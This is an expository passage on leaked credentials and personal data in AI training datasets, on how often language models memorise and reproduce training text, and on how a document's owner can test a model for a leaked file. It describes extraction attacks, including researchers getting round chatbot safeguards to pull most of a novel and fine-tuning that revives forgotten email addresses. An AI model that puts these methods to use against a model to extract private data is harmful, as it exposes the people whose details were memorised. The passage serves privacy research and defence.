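This correction accounts only for false alarms. Subramani and colleagues did not measure how many real phone numbers their detectors missed, because people would have had to read large amounts of the corpus, which would itself have exposed personal information. Detectors based on language models catch slightly more, but are too slow to run on a whole pretraining corpus.

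Passwords and access keys allow a better check. TruffleHog, a scanner made by Truffle Security, looks for strings in the right format, then tests each one with the relevant service to see whether it is a live secret, meaning one that still works. This removes most false alarms, but it misses keys that their owners have already cancelled and keys for services the scanner doesn't support.

### Live keys in archives and public datasets

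*Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes Truffle Security's scan of Common Crawl's entire December 2024 archive, which held 400 terabytes of data from 2.67 billion pages. The scan used 20 servers to process the archive's 90,000 WARC files and TruffleHog to check the websites' responses to the crawler.

The scan found 11,908 different live secrets on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in every 970. Sixty-three percent of the secrets were on more than one page. One key for Walk Score, a service that rates how walkable a neighbourhood is, appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Leon also noticed that some software firms put the same key on many of their clients' websites.

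Leon searched the raw archive, not the corpus that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on, so the article's title overstates what the scan showed. The archive probably contains many more keys than the corpus, because developers had put many of them in the code behind web pages, including nearly 1,500 for the email service Mailchimp. Text extraction of the kind used for Dolma 3 removes most of that code, so many of the 11,908 secrets would never have reached a corpus prepared in the same way. However, Leon also found far more strings that looked like secrets but that the scanner couldn't verify, and a model can learn a cancelled password as easily as a working one.

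*Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026), a Truffle Security report published in June, covers every public dataset on Hugging Face, where developers download training data. The scan of 187 million files, totaling 7.6 petabytes, found 221,303 distinct live credentials in 6,003 datasets, including 8,557 keys to Google cloud projects and 8,594 database logins.

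The company judged how serious the exposed credentials were by looking at the size and settings of what they opened, without reading the contents. Most of the databases seem to have been unimportant. Many had names such as "test", and the median size for one common type, MongoDB, was 2.8 megabytes. But one credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal information about an estimated 3.7% of the world's population, or roughly 300 million people.

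Someone pasted code containing a live key, connected with a Brazilian lending company, into a chatbot conversation that became part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of such conversations. It was then copied into other datasets about 18 times. Searching all of the company's web logs and every Common Crawl index would not have revealed the leak.

The two scans covered different collections, so the second scan's higher total doesn't show that the problem grew eighteenfold in a year and a half. Ayrey also doesn't establish which of the 6,003 datasets anyone used to train a model, and Hugging Face hosts data for many other purposes, including testing.

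Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reports the largest count so far, from The Stack v3, a snapshot of 224 million public code repositories made specifically for training models. The 543,699 credentials still worked in July 2026, almost a year after the snapshot closed, and half had been public for more than two years. The snapshot has only the latest version of each repository's main branch, so the count excludes credentials that survive only in older versions. It also excludes credentials that their owners had cancelled before the test, although these remain in the dataset.

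### Estimating from a sample

CommonPool contains 12.8 billion pairs of images and captions, so Hong and colleagues examined a random subset of 12.8 million, or one in a thousand. They used text recognition to extract writing from the images, and a Microsoft tool called Presidio to flag captions and extracted text that might identify someone. Many flags were wrong, so the researchers inspected the flagged images by eye. They found credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates.

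The researchers also estimated a total for résumés. They searched for words such as "resume" and "curriculum vitae" and were able to download 3,634 of the resulting images. Of these, 805 showed a legible document that wasn't obviously fake. They then looked for the people online and counted only the 168 résumés in which at least three details, such as a job title or a university, matched a public profile or news article.

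Each pair in the subset represents a thousand in the full dataset, so the 168 résumés in the subset give a best estimate of 168,000. A different random subset would have given a different number. For a small count in a large sample, the typical variation is about the square root of the count, here about 13, or 13,000 résumés in the full dataset. An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from 143,000 to 193,000. Hong and colleagues widened theirs to between 136,000 and 200,000 because they were making several estimates, and each one added another chance of being wrong. Their published figure of "at least 136,000" is the bottom of that range.

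They used a smaller sample for faces. CommonPool's curators had run software to find faces in the images, so that the download program could blur them. Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's face detector on 100,000 random images and found 1,445 in which it detected a face and the curators' software had detected none. By eye, they judged that 854 of these showed real people, 357 showed drawings and 234 had no face at all. Each image in this sample represents 128,000, so the estimate is

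854 × 128,000 = about 109 million images,

with an interval from 100 million to 119 million. Most of the missed faces were small, covering less than 400 square pixels (a square of 20 by 20), and would be hard to recognise.

These intervals account only for sampling error. The counts also leave out résumés in other languages, résumés that the text recognition garbled, people with no public profile, and faces that both detectors missed. Including these would raise the totals, so Hong and colleagues present their figures as lower bounds. Dead links, however, reduce the number of images that anyone downloading the dataset now would get. If the 100,000 images all came from working links, and links failed in the full dataset as often as in the subset, a complete download in April 2025 would have contained about 86 million images with missed faces.

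Job-seekers who searched CommonPool for the addresses of their own websites would probably have missed 107 of the 168 résumés, because those came from image servers belonging to Bing and Pinterest. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had a record of only 70 of the 168 addresses, which made it hard to tell when most of the résumés had first gone online.

### Confidential prose and closed datasets

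Truffle Security can count keys because a service either accepts a key or rejects it. No equivalent test exists for a board paper or a draft contract. Whether a document is confidential depends on what its owner intended and what other people agreed to, which often can't be determined from the text. A search for the word "confidential" would return email footers, blank templates and old court filings, and would miss every sensitive document that doesn't use the word.

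The number of confidential prose documents in public training datasets is therefore unknown. The counts of keys aren't even a rough guide to it, because programmers leave keys in code for reasons that have little to do with how reports leak.

An owner can still search for a particular document, but only in published datasets. Outsiders can't search the proprietary corpora used to train the leading commercial chatbots, and the invented contract's absence from Dolma 3 would be almost no evidence that it is absent from those corpora. The company would have to ask the developers for their records or test the models.

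## How often models reproduce what they were trained on

The company in the invented example can't search the corpora behind the leading chatbots, but it can question the chatbots. How worried it should be, and how much it can conclude if they don't reproduce its document, depends on how often models reproduce their training text. In experiments so far, models rarely reproduced documents that had only a few copies in the corpus, but they reproduced heavily copied texts much more often, especially when the person asking already had part of the text.

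### Measuring reproduction

Suppose the contract contains the sentence "The supplier will deliver forty castings to the Leeds depot by the third Friday of every month from next June." A tester gives a model the first four words, and the model reproduces the rest of the sentence, except that it writes "warehouse" instead of "depot".

Verbatim continuation is the strictest measure of reproduction. In the usual test, the tester gives the model 50 tokens from a document, and the model passes only if it produces the next 50 exactly.

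The longest shared span is the longest unbroken run of words that appears in both the output and the document. Here it is ten words, from "by" to "June".

Near-verbatim recall tolerates small differences:

near-verbatim recall = matching words in the same order ÷ words in the document.

A model can leak something damaging from a document even when the recall for the whole document is low. If the 16 words after the prompt were the whole document, the recall would be 15/16, or 94%. If the contract has 7,500 words, the same output gives a recall of only 0.2%, although it discloses the delivery terms. Researchers normally count only long matching passages, to exclude coincidences, so they would ignore a single sentence like this one.

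Exact matching can also miss a passage that a model has stored. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a book passage that a model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly but an 86% chance of reproducing to within five edits. The researchers' copy of the book contained a typing error that was corrected in the model's version.

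These are probabilities because a chatbot usually picks each token at random, favouring the likelier ones. The chance of a particular passage is the product of the chances of its tokens:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

If a model gives each correct token a 95% chance, it produces a 50-token passage correctly 7.7% of the time. At 99% per token, it succeeds 61% of the time. Even at 7.7%, the passage has a 55% chance of appearing at least once in ten attempts, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence that the model can't reproduce it. Many researchers remove the randomness by using greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token.

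Short matches are unreliable for a different reason, which is that a model can guess them without having seen the text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, a model with 32 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages. The model correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of passages from its training data and 1.84% of comparable passages it had never seen, so about a quarter of the apparent successes could have been good guesses. For 50 tokens, Barmina and colleagues give the rates from the same work as 0.74% for training passages and 0.02% for the others. The rate for training passages was this low even though many websites copy Wikipedia's text.

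### The Hubble experiment

When a model reproduces a passage from an ordinary training corpus, it is hard to tell whether it does so because the corpus held many copies or because the wording is predictable. Wei and colleagues separated the two causes in their Hubble experiment by inserting texts into the corpus themselves.

The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of filtered web text. For each of the four combinations, they trained one model on the plain corpus and another on the same corpus with extra texts added. The extra texts included 1,000-character passages from popular books, obscure books and recent Wikipedia articles, and invented biographies containing email addresses and identity numbers. The researchers removed matching documents already in the corpus, then randomly assigned each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256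 copies, with fewer levels for some of the smaller collections. The copies made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus in total. Because the assignment was random, a consistent difference between texts with no copies and texts with 16 must come from the copies.

The researchers tested verbatim reproduction by giving each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and comparing the next 100 tokens it generated with the original. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens reproduced Wikipedia passages with four copies in its training data no better than passages with none. An improvement first appeared at 16 copies. But the model predicted the wording of the four-copy passages measurably better than that of passages with no copies, so four copies had an effect that the verbatim test did not detect.

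Wei and colleagues also published the size of that trace in the models trained on 500 billion tokens. Each figure in the table is the chance that a model predicts a randomly chosen inserted text better than a randomly chosen text that the researchers left out, so 50% means no trace.

| Copies | Obscure books, 1B model | Obscure books, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
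| 1 | 52.0% | 53.9% | 50.6% | 53.8% |
| 4 | 50.4% | 55.6% | 55.7% | 65.2% |
| 16 | 55.2% | 73.2% | 69.6% | 89.7% |
| 64 | 73.0% | 99.6% | 92.8% | 100% |
| 256 | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 8-billion-parameter model that had seen none of the inserted texts scored between 48.6% and 54.5% on the same groups of book passages. One copy of a passage therefore had no effect distinguishable from chance, and four copies had very little effect. For the biographies, four copies had a clear effect in the larger model.

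The more of a biography a questioner already had, the more they could extract from the models. When the smaller corpus contained 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model supplied missing personal details with close to 100% accuracy if the prompt contained the rest of the text. Accuracy was much lower if the prompt contained only the person's name. The models reconstructed email addresses well from every kind of prompt, but could give a person's random identity number only when the prompt included the text leading up to it. Similarly, a model trained on a contract might reveal the supplier's contact address but not the price, or the reverse.

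Wei and colleagues also trained models on biographies in which every copy was worded differently, and the models still learned the personal details. At high copy counts, the larger model answered more accurately from a name alone when trained on reworded copies than when trained on identical ones. An owner who counts copies of a leaked contract should therefore also count news reports and summaries that repeat its terms.

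*Merlin* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that near-copies also contribute to memorisation, about 0.8 times as much as exact copies. If the three other copies of the invented contract each have small changes, the four together are equivalent to 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4 exact copies. The same summary reports that memorisation rises with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling adds about the same amount.

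### The contract in a larger model

At Hubble's scale, the company would have little reason to expect a model to recite its contract, whether the training data contained one copy or four. Commercial models are usually larger than Hubble's, which makes recitation more likely, but their training corpora are also larger, which makes it less likely.

A larger corpus dilutes the copies. With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less on nearly every test after training on 500 billion tokens than after training on 100 billion. If only a text's share of the corpus mattered, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would be equivalent to

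16 × 15 trillion ÷ 100 billion = 2,400 copies

in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. The contract has four. Even if a developer repeated each of them seven times, as the Olmo team did with its best pages, the model would see the text only 28 times.

A larger model needs fewer copies. In the table, the 8-billion-parameter model reaches 73% on obscure books with 16 copies, while the 1-billion-parameter model needs 64. With eight times as many parameters, the model needed a quarter as many copies. If that pattern continued up to 512 billion parameters, 64 times as many as 8 billion, the 2,400 copies would fall to 150.

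This estimate is a rough guide at best. It extends a trend from two model sizes and two corpus sizes, and it applies a ratio measured on faint traces to full recitation. But it would have to be wrong by a factor of nearly 40 for four copies to be enough. The estimate also covers only recitation of a whole passage, and a model could learn a single fact from the contract more easily.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* uses real books to test the effect of model size, comparing Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The larger models generally carried a higher risk of reproducing the books. Even for Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*, which all three had barely memorised, the risk was highest in the largest model.

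### Text that a model seems to have forgotten

How late in training a model sees a document also affects whether it can recite it later. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models, inserting the texts during only part of the run. Models that saw the texts only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training, while those that saw them only in the last quarter memorised more than a model that saw the same texts throughout. In versions saved during training, memorisation rose while the texts were being inserted and faded afterwards.

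Other models seem to retain early text better. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that much memorisation in the Pythia models, an open family often used in research, happens early in training. Subramani and colleagues found that the largest Pythia model they tested reproduced personal information roughly as closely halfway through training as at the end. This may be because Wei and colleagues deliberately stopped including the copies, whereas text with many copies in an ordinary corpus keeps appearing during training. In any case, the owner of an exposed document can't count on it appearing early, because a developer who doesn't know that a file is confidential has no reason to put it first.

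Poor recall doesn't prove that the information has gone, either. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied whether it can be brought back by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, usually on a small specialised dataset. They took models that had learned pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron emails, a public collection of company correspondence, and trained them on unrelated text until the models recalled fewer of the pairs. They then fine-tuned each model on 50 name-and-address pairs it had generated itself.

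GPT-2 Medium recalled 42 of 100 target addresses before the fine-tuning and an average of 63 after. Across six models, the gains ranged from 6 to 21 addresses. Li and colleagues applied the same parameter changes to a matching model that had not been trained on the 100 targets. That model produced 13 correct addresses both before and after, so the fine-tuning had not simply made the models better at guessing. Recall also rose when the 50 pairs involved entirely different people.

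The result qualifies Hubble's finding on forgetting, but it may not extend to contracts. Work email addresses often follow from a person's name, which is probably how the unexposed model got 13 right. The effect weakened sharply when the researchers replaced the addresses with random pairings, and a negotiated price is more like a random pairing than like an email address. All six models had 4 billion parameters or fewer. The method also requires fine-tuning the model and reading the probabilities it gives to tokens, which is easy with a downloaded model but not with an ordinary chatbot subscription.

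Fine-tuning can create a new leak as well as revive an old one. If a law firm fine-tuned a model on a few thousand contracts that included the exposed one, that contract would be a far larger share of the training text than in any pretraining corpus. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on student essays, invented job applications and medical cases. The models memorised more of the sensitive details when datasets were smaller and training was longer, and memorisation kept growing well after the models had stopped improving on texts they had not seen. Stopping training at that point prevented much of the memorisation, but helped least with rare details that the model couldn't work out from the rest of the text, and confidential details are often of this kind. Model size, which mattered in Hubble, had no consistent effect when training stopped at that point. *Predicting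 Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) attributes most memorisation in heavily duplicated fine-tuning datasets to the duplicates.

### Whole books from commercial chatbots

Researchers extracted training text, including people's contact details, from OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2021 and from a version of ChatGPT in 2023. In August and September 2025, researchers at Stanford and Yale tested four commercial models for the paper *Extracting books from production language models*. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more until the model refused, the book ended, or they reached their limit on requests.

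| Model | Near-verbatim recall of the first Harry Potter novel | Did the researchers first get round its safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers tried various settings and used the ones that extracted the most from each model, though they don't claim to have reached the maximum for any. The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a ranking. The models are also old by now, and Anthropic had withdrawn the Claude 3.7 Sonnet series from its chat interface by the end of November 2025.

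The same researchers tested eleven books still in copyright, and most of their experiments gave a recall of 10% or less, though a tenth of a novel is still thousands of words. They had mainly picked books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was already known to have memorised heavily, so low recall was common even among likely candidates.

The Harry Potter result shows that a commercial model can store a book-length text and that safeguards don't reliably stop the model from reproducing it. The result is weak evidence of how likely this is for an obscure file like the invented contract, which has four copies. A famous novel may appear in a corpus in many full copies, along with many quotations. The Llama 2 models had memorised far more of *The Great Gatsby* than of *Orlando*, a less widely read novel from the same decade. In Hubble, where popular and obscure books had equal numbers of copies,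 the 1-billion-parameter model memorised both about equally well, and the larger model memorised the popular ones only slightly better. Much of the advantage of famous books therefore probably comes from their number of copies.

### Ordinary questions and training-text prompts

Most people who use a chatbot don't paste in the opening of a confidential document. Barmina and colleagues compared how much training text models reproduce with and without a document's opening in the prompt. They used three models whose training corpora they had indexed: Comma, which has 7 billion parameters; DFM Decoder, which is Comma trained further, mostly in Danish; and Olmo 3, which has 32 billion parameters. They collected about 10,000 outputs for each kind of prompt and searched the corpora for matches.

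The table gives the share of outputs with at least 50 consecutive tokens from the corpus. The ranges cover the different pairings of model and corpus.

| Prompt | Outputs with a long match |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence similar to the corpus but not in it | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

Near-verbatim recall was 4 to 57 times higher when models were prompted with the openings of training documents than with either kind of ordinary sentence. The largest gap was for DFM Decoder on its Danish corpus, at 4.6% against 0.08%. Barmina and colleagues divided the number of matching words by the length of the model's output rather than the length of the document, so these percentages aren't comparable with those for the books.

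The high rates without a prompt are less alarming because most of the long matches were standard text with many copies, such as software licences, code and page templates. The researchers inspected 100 such matches for Olmo 3, and 72 were coding exercises or other code. However, 6.6% of Comma's unprompted outputs contained a long passage that occurs only once in its corpus. This seems to conflict with Hubble, but Comma was trained on the equivalent of about 4.3 passes through its dataset, so the average passage appeared in training more than four times. Some of these passages may also have had near-copies that an exact search would miss.

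When Barmina and colleagues prompted the models with the first 50 tokens of a randomly chosen training document, the models produced that document's next 50 tokens in only 1.0% to 2.2% of attempts, mostly for documents with duplicates. The other long matches came from elsewhere in the corpus. Someone with the first page of the invented contract would therefore have a poor chance of getting the second page from models like these, even if the developer had trained them on the contract.

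All three were base models, not yet trained to hold conversations. That later training could make a model more or less likely to recite its training data, and Barmina and colleagues did not test which. They also did not try prompts that name a document's title or author without quoting it, which a journalist or competitor might well use.

### Email addresses and phone numbers

A short detail is easier to reproduce than a page. Subramani and colleagues tested whether the Pythia models would reproduce 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the Pile, the corpus used to train them. They had checked these items by hand. They gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text before each item and recorded whether greedy decoding produced the item exactly.

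The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. The largest model's rate was 19.6% for email addresses and 14.2% for IP addresses, but 3% to 5% for phone numbers. Models reproduced less when given shorter prompts, though ten tokens were often enough for them to get part of an item right.

These rates are much higher than those for 50-token passages from random documents, but they probably overstate how much the models had memorised. Subramani and colleagues did not run the same test on addresses the models had never seen. A model may be able to work out an address from the person's name and employer in the preceding text, as the unexposed model in *Sleeping Secrets* apparently did. Phone numbers are harder to guess, so their lower rate may be a better guide to how often models reproduce account numbers and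 prices. The researchers also don't report how many times each item appeared in the Pile, and an address in an email signature can appear hundreds of times.

### Documents made public by accident

None of these experiments used a document known to have been published by accident, so none shows that a model has ever reproduced one. The personal-information study comes closest, since some people whose details are in the Pile may not have meant to publish them, but Subramani and colleagues did not investigate how the details got there.

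To establish such a case, someone would have to show that the document became public by accident, that the developer trained on it, and that the model produced its distinctive wording without retrieving it from the web. The developer usually holds the evidence about training. The document's owner may not want to confirm publicly that a chatbot's output is genuine, so cases could occur without anyone reporting them.

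## Testing a model for a particular document

When a chatbot's answer matches a confidential document, the match may come from retrieval, memorisation, a guess or information the user supplied. The document's owner can check these explanations with three kinds of test. The first separates retrieval from recall, the second looks for memorised wording, and the third estimates whether the document was in the training data.

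### Ruling out retrieval

The owner should first repeat the question with web search, connected files, memory of earlier conversations and all other tools switched off. Using the developer's programming interface is better still, because a finished product may add material to the prompt that the user never sees. The cleanest test is to run the model on a computer with no internet connection, but the leading commercial models can't be downloaded.

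If the text appears with search on but not with search off, the product probably retrieved it. Because answers vary, the owner needs to try several times each way, starting a new conversation each time. For every attempt, the owner should record the date, the exact model version, its training cutoff (the date its training data ends), the settings, the full prompt and answer, and any sources the chatbot cited. If the cutoff is earlier than the date the file went online, the model can't have learned the text from that exposure.

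### A character name from a private Google Doc

In August 2026 the solo developer behind Klub Kofta Studio reported that Google's AI had revealed an unreleased character from the game Operation Octo. According to TechSpot's *Google's AI somehow knew a game secret* (2026), a player was asking the AI about the game, and the developer suggested asking about unannounced content. The AI gave the name "Vantage Tripod", which the developer said existed only in a private Google Doc. Google replied that it doesn't train its foundational models on private Docs, though crawlers can index a publicly shared document if a link to it appears online.

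TechRadar's *One indie game dev is convinced Gemini just leaked information* reports that the AI also described game mechanics that the developer had written down only the day before. This counts strongly against training, because pretraining takes far longer than a day. If the AI drew on the document at all, it must have retrieved it. But eWeek's *Did Google AI Leak Unreleased Game Content From a Private Doc?* (2026) reports that the player was apparently using an incognito browser session. Google has an opt-in feature that lets its AI search use a person's own files, but eWeek found no evidence that this feature can show one person's private document to somebody else.

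A lucky guess is more plausible than it first seems. Fans already knew about a planned character called "Tripod Fish", which supplies half of the name. The AI also got some details wrong, and as TechRadar points out, nobody would have noticed other wrong guesses, however many there were. When asked for a source, the AI said it had made the name up, but this isn't evidence either way, because a language model can't reliably report where its output came from.

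The same player couldn't get the name again, and neither could TechRadar. Later answers included it but cited the developer's own Reddit post about the incident. That post had made the name available for retrieval, which ruined any further test with search switched on. So an owner who suspects a leak should keep the exact wording private until testing is finished.

Another game developer, known as kallico, did try a comparison. InternetUA's *Gemini міг злити приватні дані з Google Docs* (2026) reports that she asked Google's Gemini for ideas for her game and found that they almost completely matched her private design document. She put the same questions to Claude, which had no access to her Google files, and got generic suggestions. But Gemini and Claude differ in many other ways, and she knew what was in the document when she judged the match. A better comparison would have used Gemini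 both times, with a second design document that had never been in Google Docs and a judge who didn't know which document had been there.

### Deleted repositories in Microsoft Copilot

In February 2025 the security company Lasso announced that Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot with web search, could show people the contents of GitHub repositories that were no longer public. Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) attributes the leak to the cache of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which had kept copies of the pages from when they were public. A podcast from SANS, a security training organisation, instead attributed it to the training data of GitHub Copilot, a separate programming assistant.

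Lasso had started by investigating a claim that OpenAI was training on private repositories. The claim concerned a repository that had once been public, and Bing still listed its pages. When Lasso's researchers asked ChatGPT about it, ChatGPT invented contents based on the repository's name. The researchers then found that Bing had also indexed one of Lasso's own repositories, which had briefly been public by mistake. ChatGPT sometimes confirmed that this repository existed but gave none of its contents, while Copilot returned real data from it.

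The researchers listed repositories that had been public at some point in 2024, kept those that GitHub now reported as missing, and searched for each one in Bing's cache. They recovered 20,580 repositories and found that 16,290 organisations were affected. These numbers describe what was in the cache and don't show how many repositories Copilot had disclosed to anyone, or that any model had memorised one.

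In a press statement, Lasso (2025) says it notified Microsoft in November 2024. Microsoft removed the public links to cached pages and closed the web address that served them, but Copilot could still use the stored copies. In January 2025, Copilot gave Lasso some code from a repository that had recently disappeared from GitHub.

The cache is the better-supported explanation. Lasso found the stored pages, and a model would be unlikely to reproduce so much code from obscure repositories. Lasso doesn't describe repeating its questions with Copilot's search switched off, which would have been a more direct test. Its experience after Microsoft's fix also shows that a chatbot may have access to a copy that people can't open, so an owner can't rule out retrieval just by checking that a page is no longer on the web.

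### The prefix test and its controls

Once the owner has ruled out retrieval, they can try a prefix test, the kind of test researchers use to measure memorisation. They give the model the start of a passage from the document and check whether it continues with the same text. The passage should be hard to guess, such as an unusual delivery schedule or a list of names in a particular order, rather than a standard confidentiality clause. The continuation should be about 50 tokens long, since ten are too easy to guess.

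A prompt that gives away the answer can't show whether a model has memorised a document. When Cooper and colleagues asked a chat model to repeat passages word for word, it did so equally often whether or not the passages were in its training data. A prompt can also give away the answer less obviously. One earlier method searches automatically for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence, and treats success as a sign of memorisation. With this method, Cooper and colleagues got Llama 2 to output both a famous remark by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

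The owner therefore needs control passages, which resemble the tested passage in subject, style, length and date but have never been online. The invented company could take them from other supplier contracts that the same lawyers drafted in the same months. It would test them with the same model and settings, give every passage a score, such as the number of words reproduced in order, and calculate

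p = (1 + controls that score at least as high as the tested passage) ÷ (1 + all controls).

If the contract passage scores higher than all 99 controls, p is 1/100. This would happen 1% of the time if the model had never seen the contract and the controls were well matched. With only 19 controls, p can't fall below 5%, however high the passage scores. The calculation also assumes that the company chose the passage before seeing any results. If it tests 20 passages and accepts any with a p of 5% or less, it should expect about one false alarm.

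Cooper and colleagues assess a whole document by comparing it with another. They paired books that were in Llama 3.1's training data with newer books by the same authors, published after the model's cutoff. They then measured the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigned to every 50-token stretch of each book, and counted a stretch of the older book as memorised only if it was more probable than every stretch of the newer one. The model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* by this standard, and practically none of another novel, *Killer Instinct*.

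Controls can contain text from the training data. The control for *The Hunger Games* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", so the researchers removed such quotations before setting the threshold. The company would have to remove standard clauses from its control contracts for the same reason.

### How many attempts are enough

Even if a model has memorised a passage, it may not produce it on the first attempt. If *q* is the chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

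1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) uses coin flips to explain how repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success. One flip has a 50% chance of heads, and two flips have a 75% chance of at least one head. The paper found that an early Llama model had about a 35.2% chance of correctly continuing a well-known quotation about "careless people", so ten attempts would have a 98.7% chance of succeeding at least once.

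*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) rearranges the formula to give the number of attempts needed for a chosen probability *P* of at least one success:

n = log(1 − P) ÷ log(1 − q).

If the probability q that a single attempt produces the passage is 0.001, a tester needs about 693 attempts for a 50% chance of seeing it and about 3,000 for a 95% chance. A tester who stops after a dozen attempts would almost certainly miss it.

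If the passage doesn't appear in 1,000 attempts, the owner can put q below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, because if q were 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be about 5%. That limit may still be too high to reassure the owner, since a model with q just under it would produce the passage for most people who tried 1,000 times. The limit also applies only to one passage, one prompt and one group of settings.

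The attempts have to be independent, so each needs a new conversation and settings that allow some randomness. With greedy decoding, a thousand attempts will normally produce the same output. Refusals and answers blocked by a filter should be counted separately, because the model may still have memorised the passage.

Some models let the user see the probability of each token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) uses these probabilities to calculate q from a single query. This can reveal memorisation that sampling would miss. Cooper and colleagues estimated that a model would output only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word within 100,000 attempts, although it had memorised more than two thirds of the book.

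The formula also applies to lucky guesses. Suppose an AI has a one in a thousand chance of inventing a character name that matches one in a game's secret plans. If players of 3,000 different games each ask once, there is a 95% chance of at least one match, and people will report only the matches.

### Secrets with a known format

Some contracts contain a bank account number or another secret with a fixed format. For these, the owner can test whether the model finds the real number more probable than other numbers of the same kind. The owner places each possible number in the same sentence, ranks them by the probability the model gives them, and calculates the exposure score:

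exposure = log₂(number of possibilities) − log₂(rank of the real secret).

There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers, from 000000000 to 999999999, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. If the real number ranks first among them, its exposure is about 29.9, the maximum. Its exposure is about 19.9 if it ranks thousandth and 1 if it ranks in the middle.

If the number was not in the model's training data and nothing else makes the model favour it, every rank is equally likely. The chance of an exposure of at least 10 is then 1 in 2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Shorter secrets give weaker evidence. A whole-number discount between 0% and 99% has only 100 possible values, so even a model with no information about the contract has a 1% chance of ranking the correct discount first.

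Ranking a billion numbers takes a lot of computing, but the owner can estimate the real number's rank from a sample. If five of 10,000 random numbers are more probable than the real one, its rank is about 500,000 and its exposure about 11. If none of the 10,000 is more probable, its exposure is at least 11.7 with 95% confidence.

The possibilities must follow the real format. If genuine account numbers all start with the bank's two-digit code, the model may give every number with that code a higher probability, so the owner should compare the secret only with those numbers. A high exposure doesn't mean that people will see the number. It could rank first out of a billion and still have a probability of only one in ten million, in which case someone would need about 7 million attempts for an even chance of seeing it.

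### Membership inference

A prefix test can't detect a document that the model was trained on but doesn't reproduce. Membership inference tries to detect such documents from other evidence, usually that the model assigns the text a slightly higher probability than it would if the document hadn't been in its training data.

The simplest method measures how well the model predicts the document's tokens and classifies the document as training data if the prediction is good enough. Plain, repetitive writing is easy to predict even if the model wasn't trained on it, so other methods correct for this. One, called Zlib, compares the model's prediction with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. Another, Min-K%, uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, on the theory that a model gives odd wording a higher probability if it was trained on it.

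Researchers compare methods by AUC, which was given as a percentage for the Hubble models' traces. AUC is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a training text than to an outside one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Early studies reported AUCs of around 0.8, but much of that success came from their choice of texts. A widely used test called WikiMIA took its training texts from old Wikipedia articles and its outside texts from articles written after 2023. A method could score well by recognising newer events and topics, without detecting whether the model had been trained on a text.

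*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) showed this problem with two groups of Wikipedia articles, one older and one written after 2023. The model had trained on neither group, but the methods still distinguished them. An owner would make the same mistake by comparing a contract from 2025 with controls from 2019.

The most powerful methods calibrate against reference models, which are similar models trained with and without the text being tested. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 of them, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. The best AUC under realistic training conditions was just under 0.7, even with 128 reference models for each test. They also found no correlation between how easily a text could be identified and how easily it could be extracted. A document's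 owner couldn't use this approach on a large commercial model. *SoK* (2024), a review of membership inference, calls such repeated training impractical because pretraining costs so much.

In *OLMo-Detect*, published in October 2026, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared 18 methods on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They matched the two groups of texts on vocabulary, and on date and quality where they could. To check the match, they trained a simple classifier to separate the groups by their words alone, and it did no better than chance. The best methods, which included Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest, had an average AUC of 0.68.

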